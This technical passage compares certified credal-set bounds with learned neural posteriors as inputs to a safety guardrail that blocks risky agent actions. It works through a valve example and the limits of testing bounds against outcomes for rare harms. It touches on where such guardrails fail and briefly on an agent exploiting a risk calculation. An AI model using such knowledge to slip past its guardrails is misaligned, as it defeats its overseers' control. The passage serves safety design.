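Suppose the true risk of opening a valve is 12%. One team uses a small credal network that leaves out corrosion, and computes an exact upper probability of 5%. Another team trains a large neural network on all the plant's records, and it outputs 9% where the exact posterior would be 11%. The second team doesn't know the size of this calculation error, and its 9% isn't a bound, but it is closer to the true risk. A guardrail with an 8% threshold would allow the action based on the certified 5% and block it based on the uncertified 9%.

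The argument for credal sets is strongest when engineers know the system well and can agree on ranges for its parameters. Nobody has to choose a single prior, the error has a known direction, and an agent can't exploit the calculation. But the model must be small enough to solve or simple enough to bound from outside, and the bound may still be too loose to permit anything useful.

Learned posteriors have the advantage when the important causes of harm are too numerous or too poorly understood for a hand-built model, because a rich model is more likely to contain a theory close to the truth. However, a theory can be close to the truth on ordinary data and still predict harm badly. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, their convergence result still applies to the theories with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. These theories best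 predict the observations, but they may predict accidents badly if the observations include few accidents.

A guardrail can use both and compare the larger number with its threshold. If either number is a valid bound for an action, so is the larger one. In the example, with a three-point margin on the learned estimate, the guardrail would compare 5% with 12% and block the action. It would also block more harmless actions than either method alone, and would gain little if both models came from the same incomplete records.

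Outcomes can reveal a bad model of either kind if the harm is common and survivable. If valves with a certified bound of 5% leak in 12 of 100 uses, the bound is almost certainly wrong, because a risk of 5% would produce 12 or more leaks less than 1% of the time. This test has little power for rare harms. After 100,000 uses without an accident, the true risk could still be about 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times a certified bound of one in a million.
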